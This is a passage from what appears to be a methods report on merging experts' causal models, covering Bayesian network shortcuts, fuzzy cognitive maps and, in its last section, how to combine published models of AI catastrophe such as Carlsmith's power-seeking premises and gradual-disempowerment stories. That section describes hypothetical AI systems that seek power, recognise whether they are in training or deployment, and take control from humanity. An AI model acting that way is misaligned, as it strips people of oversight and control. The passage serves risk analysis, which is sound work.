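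Noisy-OR also adds an independence judgment that the experts may not hold. If drought and conflict start out independent, noisy-OR keeps them independent after we learn that there is no famine, because it calculates the chance of no famine by multiplying a separate factor for each cause. The expert who gave 80% would disagree. She would take a drought without famine as evidence against conflict, because drought and conflict together would probably have caused famine.

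The ranked nodes method is for variables with ordered states, such as low, medium and high. It places the states on a scale from 0 to 1, takes a weighted average of the parents' positions, and spreads the probability around that point. Suppose food supply depends on crop yield and security, and yield has twice the weight. If low, medium and high are at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, a high yield with low security gives

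(2 × 5/6 + 1/6) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.61.

The most likely food supply is therefore medium, and a high supply is more likely than a low one. An expert needs to give only the relative weight and the spread, instead of 18 probabilities. But with a weighted average, a fall in security moves the centre by the same amount whether the harvest was good or bad, so the method can't represent an expert's view that security matters mainly when food has to come from elsewhere.

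With interpolation, a team asks experts about a few combinations of conditions and calculates the rest, as the wild-pig software did. Suppose pigs can keep cool with either water or shade. An expert might rate a place with food, water and shade as 90% likely to be suitable, and 85% if only one of water and shade is missing. A rule that adds the two 5-point losses gives 80% if both are missing, but she might say 10% because the pigs couldn't keep cool. The team could check for such errors by asking her about a few of the combinations it calculated.

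Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, consider the usual assumption too strong for most complex systems. They suggest grouping the causes, letting those within a group interact, and treating only the groups as separate influences. For six yes-or-no causes, a full table needs 64 numbers and noisy-OR needs six. If the causes form three pairs, a version of noisy-OR needs nine, because each pair has one number for each cause alone and one for both together. That would be enough to record the 80% risk from drought with conflict. The experts would then have to agree on which causes interact, and they may disagree about this part of the structure too.

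### Testing the network

Teams often test a network by entering the facts of a familiar case. In a BARD training problem, about 1% of swimmers use a banned drug. The test detects 95% of users and gives a false positive for 2% of everyone else. A swimmer, Sam, fails two tests, which raises the probability that she used the drug from 1% to about 32%, and then to 96%. Her doctor then confirms that she was taking a permitted medicine that raises the false positive rate to 10%, and the probability falls to 49%. If an analyst had left out the arrows from the medicine to the test results, the probability would have stayed at 96%, and entering Sam's case would have revealed the mistake.

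Such tests work less well when the same people supply the model and the expected answers, because the tests can then reveal that a modeller misunderstood the experts but not that the experts are wrong. The COVID-19 team gave its graphs rough numbers and checked that they reproduced typical courses of the disease discussed in the workshops. In *Bridging the gaps in test interpretation of SARS-CoV-2 through Bayesian network modelling*, the modellers chose preliminary numbers that made the network behave as they and the experts expected.

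Mascaro and colleagues also showed their graphs to new experts. In eleven of the follow-up meetings, experts reviewed a graph from a workshop, and ten of these meetings included someone who hadn't helped to build it. This is a better test, but an expert who sees a finished graph may accept an arrow she wouldn't have drawn herself. Asking her to draw her own graph first would be more informative.

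To test its predictions, the team simplified one of its graphs into a network for hospital patients and estimated the network's probability tables from a patient database. The network predicted outcomes about as well as standard statistical models that make no causal claims. This is useful for a tool meant to explain its predictions, but it is weak evidence that the arrows are correct, because graphs with different arrows can give the same predictions. Trials of treatments would test the arrows better.

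### The controlled test of BARD

BARD came out of a research programme for US intelligence analysts, who usually work alone. In *Individuals vs. BARD*, Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 198 people to 25 teams using BARD and 58 people to work alone with Google's office software. Those working alone also learned pen-and-paper methods for calculating probabilities. Over five weeks, everyone wrote reports on three problems, two of them in two parts. The markers didn't know which method had produced a report, although its format sometimes gave them a clue.

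| Problem | Average for BARD teams | Average for individuals | Points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 7.4 | 3.5 | 13 |
| Kernel error, part 1 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 18 |
| Kernel error, part 2 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 16 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 16 |

The teams outscored the individuals on every problem by 1.4 to 2.2 times the standard deviation of the individuals' scores, which is a very large effect. Even so, the teams earned only about a quarter to a third of the points on the cyberattack problem, partly because the markers gave points for explanations that people often leave out. About half the participants in each condition dropped out before the end.

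The experiment can't separate the benefit of BARD from the benefit of working in a group, because no groups worked without it. Korb and colleagues think it highly unlikely that groups using ordinary software would have won on these problems, but they didn't test this. In an earlier experiment without groups, *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* compared 29 people who used BARD with 30 who had only general training in reasoning. The BARD users scored 0.8 standard deviations higher, so building a network seems to help even without a group.

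Bolger, Nyberg and colleagues tested the arrows more directly in *Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process*. Participants drew graphs for two problems, rated six other graphs for each, and could then revise their own. The revised graphs were closer to the correct answer than the originals, and the top-rated graphs were closer still. But according to Korb and colleagues, the researchers had selected the six graphs from ones drawn earlier by similar participants, so they didn't come from a live group.

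All these problems had correct answers, and in the main experiment the problem statements also supplied the probabilities. The participants had the same information and needed to reason correctly from it. Specialists in drought and war have different information, and nobody can check their graph against a correct one. The experiments are good evidence that BARD helps people avoid reasoning errors, but they don't show that it settles disagreements between experts about causes.

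### Disagreements that the final graph leaves out

Discussion can do things that no voting or pooling rule can. An expert may discover that she never considered a cause that a colleague thinks is important, or that they were using the same word differently. Experts can also share evidence and change their minds. If they all end up with the same graph for the same reasons, they don't need an aggregation rule.

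If the experts still disagree, someone has to decide which arrows to draw. When a facilitator decides, she uses her own judgement instead of a fixed rule, so an outsider can't tell whether she would have treated the same disagreement differently in another group. The impossibility theorem about voting on arrows doesn't constrain her, because she can consider whole graphs and the experts' reasons. But she still has to favour some experts over others, and readers can't see that choice if only the final graph is published.

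A consensus can also look better supported than it is. The COVID-19 experts started from drafts that one team had prepared, and many relied on the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 35 independent experts would be.

It is hard to tell how often published networks leave out a dispute about arrows. Nicholson and colleagues observed in 2020 that there was no accepted standard for documenting how a team had built its network. In their review of table-shortening methods, Drury and colleagues cite counts showing that experts supplied at least some of the probabilities in 59 of 69 networks for environmental risk, and in 36 of 44 for the benefits people get from ecosystems. These counts don't show how many teams had experts who disagreed about the structure, or what happened to the disputed arrows.

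Teams could record this with little extra work. BARD already collects a graph from each member before the discussion. A team could publish those graphs, or at least report how many experts drew each disputed arrow before and after the discussion. It could then recalculate its main recommendation with each of those arrows added, removed or reversed. If the recommendation changes, the people acting on it need to know about the disagreement.

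## How are stakeholders' fuzzy cognitive maps merged?

Building a Bayesian network in workshops takes many hours of specialists' time, so it is impractical for an agency that wants to consult hundreds of farmers or anglers. The agency can instead ask each participant to draw a fuzzy cognitive map, a graph of concepts joined by causal links with weights between -1 and 1. It can then merge any number of maps by averaging their weights. Bart Kosko introduced these maps in the 1980s.

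### From a drawing to a simulation

A map can be written as a matrix, a table with one row and one column for each concept. The weight in the row for conflict and the column for food prices is the direct effect of conflict on food prices. A positive weight means that conflict raises prices, a negative weight means that it lowers them, and zero means that it has no direct effect.

To simulate the map, a modeller gives every concept a starting value between 0 and 1, then calculates its next value:

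next value of j = Φ(sum over all i of the value of i × the weight from i to j).

The function Φ converts the sum to a value from 0 to 1. The simplest version is a threshold, which sets a concept to 1 if the sum is positive and to 0 otherwise. The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), allows values in between. The modeller repeats the calculation until the values stop changing or start to cycle.

*Beyond DAGs* (Osoba and Kosko, 2019) illustrates this with dolphins and a shark. The map starts with only the shark switched on. The shark makes the dolphins cluster and flee, which tires them. Tired dolphins rest, and resting dolphins attract a shark, so the map returns to its starting point and repeats the four steps. The modeller represents a shark that keeps chasing by holding its value at 1, and the map then settles into a different cycle of three steps.

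Fuzzy cognitive maps can contain loops, so a group that merges them can drop the acyclicity condition from the theorem about voting on arrows. Hana, Igor and Julia could keep the whole circle of poor harvests, famine and conflict. If each of them gives a weight of 1 to the arrows in their own map, every arrow in the circle has an average weight of 2/3.

The weights are not conditional probabilities. Osoba and Kosko point out that weights can be negative, and that influence passes along chains in a map in a way that conditional probabilities do not. The probability of B given A times the probability of C given B doesn't generally equal the probability of C given A. If A and B never happen together, the product is zero, even though C may be certain given A.

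A map therefore has no joint distribution, and formally encodes no independence judgments that averaging could destroy, but it does encode judgments about direct effects. If every participant gives a link a weight of zero, the average is also zero, but it can also be zero when every participant thinks the link exists, because positive and negative weights can cancel.

### When opposite signs cancel

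Suppose one farmer gives the effect of a dam on village incomes a weight of +0.8, and another gives it −0.6. The average is +0.1, the same as if both thought the dam would help slightly. An official who sees only the merged map will think the dam hardly matters, even though the farmers disagree about whether it will help or harm them.

Kosko's original remedy was to add an opposite, which he called a dis-concept, for each concept. The first farmer's link then runs to "higher incomes" and the second's to "lower incomes", with average weights of 0.4 and 0.3. The merged map keeps both opinions but has twice as many concepts. A simpler option is to publish the number of positive and negative answers beside each average.

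Averaging can also confuse the strength of an effect with the number of people who believe in it. Osoba and Kosko suggest asking experts only for signs, because people find strengths hard to state and may give different numbers on different days. If six of ten experts give a link +1 and the others give it 0, its average is 0.6. The average would also be 0.6 if all ten had rated the effect as moderately strong, at 0.6.

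### Links that someone never mentioned

A participant who leaves out a link may have rejected it or never considered it. The agency can count the omission as a zero or leave that person out of the average for that link.

| Answers from four people | Average if silence means zero | Average if silence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, and three silent | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.8, −0.6, and two silent | 0.05 | 0.1 |
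| 0.6 from all four | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Counting an omitted link as zero almost erases specialist knowledge. If only one of 200 anglers knows about a link and gives it a weight of 0.8, its average weight is 0.004. Treating omissions as missing data keeps the average at 0.8, even if the other 199 anglers left out the link because they thought it was wrong.

Merging methods differ in how they treat concepts and links that a participant leaves out. Osoba and Kosko take an omitted concept to mean that the expert considers it causally irrelevant. *Developing an eMental health monitoring module for older mourners* treats unrated links as missing data, because clinicians were asked to rate only some of them. Published methods do not always make the choice clear. *Evaluating poverty alleviation strategies in a developing country*, which merged 160 maps, defines the number k in its averaging formula both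 as the number of participants who supported a link and as the number interviewed. The first definition would exclude participants who did not mention the link, while the second would count them as zeros. As with missing arrows in a causal graph, the agency can avoid the choice by asking people what they meant.

### Simulating the average or averaging the simulations

An agency can merge the maps and simulate the result, or simulate each map and average the outcomes. The two methods can give different answers, because effects multiply along a path and the squashing function isn't linear.

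For example, Rosa thinks that a new road would bring farm workers into a district and that more workers would raise household incomes. Viktor thinks that the road would let workers leave and that incomes would rise because fewer people would share the land. Rosa gives both links +0.8, and Viktor gives both −0.8.

| | Income without the road | Income with the road |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa's map | 0.60 | 0.63 |
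| Viktor's map | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Average map | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These values are calculated with the logistic function. Rosa and Viktor both expect the road to raise incomes, but for incompatible reasons, like the supporters of Mongin's bridge. Their links cancel when averaged, so the average map predicts no effect.

A merged map can also predict something that no participant expects. Suppose concepts follow the threshold rule and there is one poor harvest. In Hana's map, famine and then conflict follow, and then every concept switches off. In Julia's map only famine follows, and in Igor's nothing does. But in their merged map the conflict causes another poor harvest, and the cycle never ends. This cycle could be a real discovery if each of them had studied only part of the system, but it is an artefact of the merger if any one of them is entirely right.

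Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026), in *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, made seven artificial experts by randomly altering a 13-concept map of stroke risk. One expert's map always settled into the same constant state, another had a three-step cycle, and a third had a five-step cycle. The equally weighted average of the experts' maps had two constant states and two cycles. Osoba and Kosko report earlier simulations in which merged maps tended to have cycles like those of the individual maps, but call these results preliminary. An agency should therefore run the individual maps as well as the merged one, and look for an explanation if the results differ.

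### The steps in practice

*Ecological Models Based on People's Knowledge* (Özesmi and Özesmi, 2004) proposes a multi-step procedure for building ecological models from the knowledge of experts and local people. Software now makes much of this work easier. Mental Modeler, which Steven Gray and colleagues developed, lets users define concepts, link them and run "what if" scenarios.

Before merging the maps, the agency has to match their concepts. "Clean water" and "water quality" may be the same thing, while "pollution" is roughly their opposite, so the agency has to reverse the signs of its links before combining it with them. *Fuzzy cognitive mapping in participatory research and decision making* (Sarmiento, Cockcroft and colleagues, 2024) reviews projects in which participants look for duplicates and researchers group related concepts into themes.

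Giving everyone the same concepts avoids much of this work but can hide disagreement. *Participatory modelling for poverty alleviation using fuzzy cognitive maps* (Papageorgiou, Singh and colleagues, 2020) studied a large anti-poverty programme in India. Thirty-one officials chose 20 main concepts and drew the links between them. More than 600 participants, working alone or in small groups, then rated these links in 179 maps. The researchers invited them to add links, but nobody did. The wording of the concepts also made every link positive, so opposite signs could not cancel when the maps were merged. The merged map therefore shows how strongly participants rated the officials' links, but not whether they would have drawn the same ones themselves.

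Next, the agency gives all the matrices the same rows and columns by adding a row and a column of zeros to each participant's matrix for every concept that appears only in other participants' maps. Unless the agency marks these zeros as missing, leaving out a concept counts as claiming that it has no effect. The merged matrix stays manageable because each link needs only one number. For example, *A generic shallow lake ecosystem model based on collective expert knowledge* (2006) combined eight scientists' maps into one with 32 variables and 113 links.

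The agency then chooses weights for the participants. If it considers one expert twice as credible as another, it can give them weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and it can vary these from link to link. Other schemes need more care:

- **Confidence:** Papageorgiou and colleagues also built versions of their maps in which they multiplied each link's strength by the participant's confidence in it. A link rated 10 out of 10 with low confidence then has a weight of 0.4, the same as one rated 4 out of 10 with very high confidence.
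- **Rank:** the same study tested ordered weighted averaging, which attaches weights to the highest answer, the second highest and so on, whoever gave them. This lets an agency lean towards the higher or lower estimates of every link.
- **Distinctiveness:** Adigun and colleagues transform the maps with a formula modelled on Bayes' theorem, then give more weight to experts whose transformed maps differ most from the mixture in their predictions. They treat all the experts as equally credible, so an expert who is simply wrong could gain weight.

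Osoba and Kosko use the law of large numbers to justify averaging. If the participants are a random sample and their answers don't vary too much, the merged map approaches the population's average map as the sample grows. But the population may share a mistake, and a larger sample won't correct it.

### Do merged maps resemble scientists' maps?

In *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems*, Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2020) tested this with the northern pike fishery in north-western Germany, where angling clubs manage their own waters. The participants were 135 anglers, 52 club managers and 31 fisheries managers. Each drew a map of what affects pike, using a shared set of concept cards, such as spawning grounds and angling pressure, and could leave cards out or add new ones. The researchers compared the merged maps with the average of maps from 17 fishery scientists.

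The researchers averaged the maps within each of the three groups, then made a merged map by taking the median of the three group averages for each link. Of the links that were strong (a weight of at least 0.33) in either the merged map or the scientists' map, about 70% were strong in both. The overlap with the scientists' map was between 53% and 63% for the three groups' separate maps, and about 30% for randomly generated ones. In 10,000 random "what if" scenarios, the merged map's results were also closer on average to those of the scientists' map than any single group's were.

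The method of merging made a large difference. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems* (Aminpour Mohammadabadi, 2020), a dissertation that reprints the study, scores each method by how closely its map matches the scientists' map in structure and behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of all 218 maps | 0.36 |
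| Average of the three group averages | 0.56 |
| Median of the three group averages | 0.65 |

When Aminpour and colleagues averaged everyone's maps together, adding participants reduced the error at first but then increased it. When they took the median of the group averages instead, the error kept falling. They think that people in the same role influence one another and come to share biases, which a simple average amplifies.

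They didn't measure this influence, however, and another explanation is possible. A simple average gives anglers 62% of the weight and fisheries managers 14%, whereas averaging the group averages gives each group a third. Among those who answered a questionnaire, 85% of the fisheries managers had trained for that role, compared with 7% of the anglers. Part of the improvement may come from giving trained people more weight. Training can't explain all of the crowd's success, because the merged map matched the scientists' map better than the fisheries managers' own map did.

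The study measured agreement with scientists rather than accuracy about pike. German anglers must take a 30-hour course that includes some aquatic ecology, so they may have learned some of the same ideas as the scientists. Aminpour and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not hold where users are less involved in managing the fishery, or where people dispute which concepts belong in the model. The second limitation matters most for experts whose models use different variables.

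Some further evidence suggests that diverse groups do better. In a later study of striped bass in Massachusetts, also in the dissertation, scientists rated merged maps from commercial fishers, recreational fishers, managers and a mixture of all three. Maps from the more diverse groups came closer to the scientists' views. But the two studies share a lead researcher, and both use scientists' opinions as the standard. *Stakeholder diversity matters* also found an advantage for diverse groups in a bonefish fishery, but it pooled their knowledge of the stock's status and trends, not their causal maps. A stronger test would use a merged map to predict the effects of a new fishing rule, then compare the predictions with what happens to the fish.

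### Why a map's output is not a risk estimate

The values in a simulation depend on the squashing function. If the inputs to famine add up to 0.8, the standard logistic function gives famine a value of 0.69, one five times as steep gives 0.98, and a threshold gives 1. The stakeholders' opinions are the same in all three cases, so none of these values is a probability of famine. *Participatory Development and Analysis of a Fuzzy Cognitive Map*, about a regional economy based on biological resources, explains that such values can be interpreted only relative to one another.

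The share of scenarios in which a map predicts an outcome isn't the probability of that outcome either. Osoba and Kosko built a map of relations between the United States and China from Graham Allison's argument that a rising power and an established one tend towards war. The map predicted warlike conflict in nearly 80% of input scenarios. That share would be the probability of conflict only if the map were correct and all the scenarios were equally likely, which they assume only for counting.

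The maps are more useful for exploring the possible effects of an action than for reasoning from effects back to causes. A modeller can represent an intervention by holding a concept at a fixed value, then check whether other concepts rise or fall and whether the result differs from one group's map to another's. Osoba and Kosko say that a user may have to try many inputs to find what could have led to an observed result.

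Sarmiento and colleagues reviewed 25 uses of fuzzy cognitive maps in nine countries, mostly in health research. They say they used the maps to share views and inform discussion, "not as predictive models". In Botswana, for example, maps of the causes of violence against young women helped update a docudrama in a prevention programme. An agency that needs the probability of a famine could use a merged map to choose which causes to include in a Bayesian network, but it would still have to ask people for the probabilities.

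## Can AI catastrophe models with different causal stories be combined?

A modeller can merge or pool some of the published models of AI catastrophe, but many describe different routes to harm, and some use "catastrophe" for very different outcomes. The methods for combining famine models still apply, though they are harder to use here because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check the models against.

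### What the models contain

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a chain of six premises about what will happen by 2070. The premises concern "APS" systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as research or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what they would gain from power over people.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
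2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

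Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. His figures are 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. In a Bayesian network, his figures would fill in only one entry of each premise's probability table, the one where all the earlier premises are true. The chain therefore gives no estimate of the risk in a world where, say, the incentives are weak but someone builds APS systems anyway. Carlsmith says his product is a lower bound for this reason, and that he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises.

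*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps a much wider set of disputes. Its variables include the paths to high-level machine intelligence, whether AI will improve itself suddenly or slowly, whether training will produce systems that pursue their own goals, how much safety research helps, and several ways of losing control. The software version can store probabilities for these variables. A later model from the same project starts from Carlsmith's six premises. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of Carlsmith's reviewers, and the model adds an "outside view" based on analogies and general arguments.

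An earlier model called ASI-PATH represents a disagreement between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel about artificial superintelligence. Seth Baum, Anthony Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy used it in 2017 to separate three questions: whether people can evaluate an AI's values, whether they can give it values they approve of, and whether it might develop such values by itself.

In stories of gradual disempowerment, companies and governments replace people with AI because it does the work better or more cheaply. Once these institutions no longer depend on people's labour or support, they have less reason to serve people's interests, and people have less power to object. None of this requires an AI to seize anything. These stories are qualitative and have no agreed probabilities.

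Models of misuse start with criminals or terrorists instead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from each success. If 50 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $3 million, the expected damage is $30 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of groups and the success rate, the expected damage rises to $120 million. Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how an AI system's benchmark scores should change each factor.

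*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian network for deciding when the risk from an AI system becomes intolerable. Its variables might include the quality of AI-generated attack code and the persuasiveness of AI-written messages. The network would combine test results, past incidents and expert opinion by treating each expert's estimate as the result of an imaginary sample. For example, an estimate of 30% with a weight of ten cases counts as three successes in ten. If 20 of the next 40 real attempts succeed, the estimate becomes 23 in 50, or 46%. The weight depends on the expert's confidence, so an overconfident expert's estimate would get too much weight.

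| Model | Outcome | Horizon | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | His own judgement |
| Software model based on his premises | The same | The user chooses | The user, the reviewers and outside-view arguments |
| Murray and colleagues | Damage, in dollars for cyberattacks | One year | Past data, benchmarks and experts |
| Jackson and colleagues | Whether a risk threshold has been crossed | Updated as evidence arrives | Tests, incidents and experts |

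### Do the models share any variables?

Variable names are a poor guide to whether two models are describing the same thing. In 2023, superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, assessed Carlsmith's argument and gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be possible and affordable by 2070. In the same project, they gave only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by that year. A modeller who merged the two into one variable called "advanced AI" could halve or double her final answer without noticing.

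The same difficulty arises with *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), whose chain looks almost like Carlsmith's. The review matches its claims to his premises and describes the two sets as closely related but not identical. Carlsmith requires that a system understand what it would gain from power. The nearest claim in the review is that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. A system could know that it is being tested without having any idea how to gain power. The review's claim about power-seeking also lacks Carlsmith's threshold of $1 trillion in damage, so it could be true when his fourth premise is false.

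The meaning of "catastrophe" varies even more. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the term for risks of events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The AI company xAI sets the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion. Carlsmith's fourth premise involves a thousand times as much damage, and he counts the outcome as a catastrophe only if humanity also loses power permanently.

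Where models do share a variable, a modeller can apply the earlier compatibility test by checking whether one model's account of that variable contains the other's. Neel Nanda, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, wanted a separate variable for warning shots (smaller failures that alert people to the danger). A model with this change could pass the test. Suppose a warning shot has a 50% chance of happening, and the fourth premise has a probability of 50% after one and 80% without one. The average is 65%, which is Carlsmith's figure. If the new model also reproduces his 40% for the fifth premise, it contains his chain and adds a detail.

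Carlsmith's chain and the gradual story fail the test. They share the variable "humanity is disempowered", but each gives it a cause that the other leaves out, as the two models of disorder in American prisons did. A merged model can still contain both causes, because Carlsmith only set the other cause aside and didn't reject it. He says that there are many other ways to worry about AI, and that his estimate excludes scenarios that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking. But neither model gives the chance of disempowerment when both processes are under way at once, so someone has to supply it.

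Carlsmith's chain and the misuse models pass the test only because they have almost nothing in common. Murray and colleagues' method could estimate the chance of more than $1 trillion of damage in a year, which sounds like Carlsmith's fourth premise, but that premise covers only damage from systems that seek power for themselves. A misuse model counts damage by people who use AI systems. Joining the two graphs without arrows between them would treat misuse and misalignment as independent, although nobody has argued that they are. One of Carlsmith's anonymous reviewers objected to his framing because it neglects correlations between the two. More capable systems would make both more likely, so a merged model needs at least a variable for capability with an arrow to each.

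| Pair | What they share | What a modeller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith and reviewers who use his premises | Every variable | Pool the numbers |
| Carlsmith and a version with warning shots | Every variable but one | Merge, if the numbers agree |
| Bostrom and Goertzel | The same questions, with different answers | Weight the two models or keep both |
| Carlsmith and gradual disempowerment | Disempowerment | Add a second route |
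| Carlsmith and a cyberattack model | Possibly AI capability | Link them through a common cause |

### Averaging the reviewers' answers

Carlsmith's reviewers are the best test case for pooling, because nine of the twelve gave a usable figure for each of the same six premises. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, collected the reviews.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Range of the nine reviewers | Their average | Superforecasters |
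|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 25% to 90% | 62% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 67% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 52% | 58% |
| 4. Damage over $1 trillion | 65% | 10% to 90% | 58% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% to 95% | 53% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 84% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | | 5.6% | 0.2% |

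Multiplying each reviewer's own figures for the premises and then averaging the nine results gives 11.2%. Averaging the reviewers' figures for each premise first and then multiplying the averages gives half that, 5.6%, which makes the reviews look like strong support for Carlsmith's original estimate.

In the earlier famine example, two experts each gave 0.09, and averaging step by step raised the answer to 0.25. Here it lowers the answer. The two famine experts were pessimistic about opposite steps, while several of Carlsmith's reviewers are pessimistic or optimistic about most of the chain. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are above the average on all six premises. Multiplying each one's six probabilities gives 44% and 30%, which together make up nearly three quarters of the total across all reviewers. Averaging premise by premise replaces these consistently high or low views with a moderate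 view that few of the reviewers hold.

The two methods also produce different probabilities after a disaster. Suppose that power-seeking systems have just caused $1 trillion of damage, so the first four premises are true. Averaging the reviewers' probabilities for the fifth premise would put the chance of disempowerment at 53%. But the disaster is also evidence about how much weight each reviewer should get. Kokotajlo gave the first four premises a joint probability of 47%, and David Thorstad gave them less than 0.01%. If all nine reviewers started with equal weights, Kokotajlo's weight would rise from 11% to 32% and Thorstad's would fall almost to zero. The chance of disempowerment would then be 74%.

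As with Ana and Ben, averaging each step separately assumes that someone who is right about one step is no more likely to be right about the next. That is doubtful here because the same considerations affect several premises. Kokotajlo, for instance, thinks that much of the optimism depends on warning shots, and that there are many ways to end up without suitable ones. If he is right, he is more likely to be right about both the fourth and fifth premises. For these reviewers, 11.2% is therefore the better average, though it still gives everyone equal weight.

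Other pooling rules give other answers, partly because Thorstad's final figure is so low, at about 0.00002%.

| Method | All nine reviewers | Without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Average each premise, then multiply | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| Average the final answers | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| Median of the final answers | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| Logarithmic pool of the final answers | 1.3% | 5.2% |

Adding this reviewer lowers the logarithmic pool's probability by three quarters. A drop that large would be reasonable if he had seen decisive evidence the others lacked, but his reviews of the premises are arguments that anyone can read and assess. The choice of pooling rule affects the result about as much as the choice of reviewers.

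All four methods leave out people who reject Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem. Nate Soares, for example, thinks that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, and he put the risk above 77%. Averaging all twelve reviewers' overall estimates, with Soares counted as 77%, gives about 17%. Some of the nine also gave overall estimates that differ from the product of their probabilities for the premises. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, while his product was 44%, and he objected that long chains of premises bias people towards low answers.

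Carlsmith discusses this bias. People may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so every added premise lowers the product. They may also fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier premises came true. He restated his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he admits he chose these figures to be consistent with the first set, so the agreement doesn't show that he avoided the bias.

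The superforecasters' forecasts have a similar gap. Their aggregate forecasts for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their aggregate forecast for all six together was 1%. An official who had only the premise forecasts and multiplied them would get one-fifth of the risk the superforecasters stated.

The MTAIR project's software handles disagreement by treating the reviewers' probabilities for each premise as a sample from a wider population of opinion and fitting a distribution to them. It can then estimate, for example, that about 10% of experts in that population would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% above 27%. This is more informative than a single average, but the reviewers were not a random sample of any population, so these percentages describe the fitted distribution better than they describe experts in general.

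Such a model also has to keep each reviewer's answers together. If it draws a value for each premise separately, it will combine Kokotajlo's answer to one premise with Thorstad's answer to the next. The average over many such draws is the product of the premises' averages, so the method gives 5.6% again.

### Rival routes and additive routes

Averaging is suitable for rival models, only one of which can be right, but not for models that describe different ways the same outcome could happen, because both ways may be possible.

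Suppose Uma thinks that AI systems might seize power, and puts the chance at 20%. Ravi thinks that people might gradually hand over power, and also puts the chance at 20%. If exactly one of these stories is true of the world and each is equally likely to be the true one, the risk is

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 20% = 20%.

If both routes are open and independent, humanity has to avoid both, so the risk is

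1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%.

Without assuming independence, the combined probability could be anywhere from 20%, if the two routes always occur together, to 40%, if they never do. A shared precondition lowers it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI arrives and that, if it does, each route has an independent 40% chance of ending in disempowerment. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the combined probability is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 32%.

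The value of a policy changes too. Suppose a technical advance makes it impossible for AI systems to seize power but does nothing to prevent gradual handover.

| Assumption | Risk before the advance | Risk after it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one story is true | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Both routes are open and independent | 36% | 20% | 16 points |
| Both are open, but only if advanced AI arrives | 32% | 20% | 12 points |

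Keeping the two models separate in a credal set, the set of distributions used earlier for Ana and Ben, doesn't solve this problem. If each model leaves out the other's route, the upper probability is only 20%, which is too low if both routes are open. The modeller has to build a model with both routes before deciding which models belong in the set.

The same mistake is easy to make with published estimates. Suppose someone averages Carlsmith's 5% for existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI with a 1% estimate for existential catastrophe from misuse. The result, 3%, is lower than the risk from power-seeking alone. Because the two estimates are for different events, she should calculate the probability that at least one happens, which is about 6%, or somewhat less if they often occur together.

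In his review, Lifland put the chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at 30% and the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at roughly 35% to 40%, so the other routes add 5 to 10 points. This means he thinks there is a 7% to 14% chance that AI will contribute to a catastrophe in some other way if power-seeking AI doesn't cause one. Asking every expert for both figures would show which routes each expert's main estimate covers.

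Routes can also affect each other. One anonymous reviewer pointed out that the warning shots in Carlsmith's argument might come from human misuse. A serious AI-assisted attack could lead governments to restrict the most capable systems, which would lower the later risk of a takeover. It could also raise that risk, if governments respond by giving AI systems more control over defence. A model that calculates the risks from misuse and takeover separately and combines them at the end leaves out both effects.

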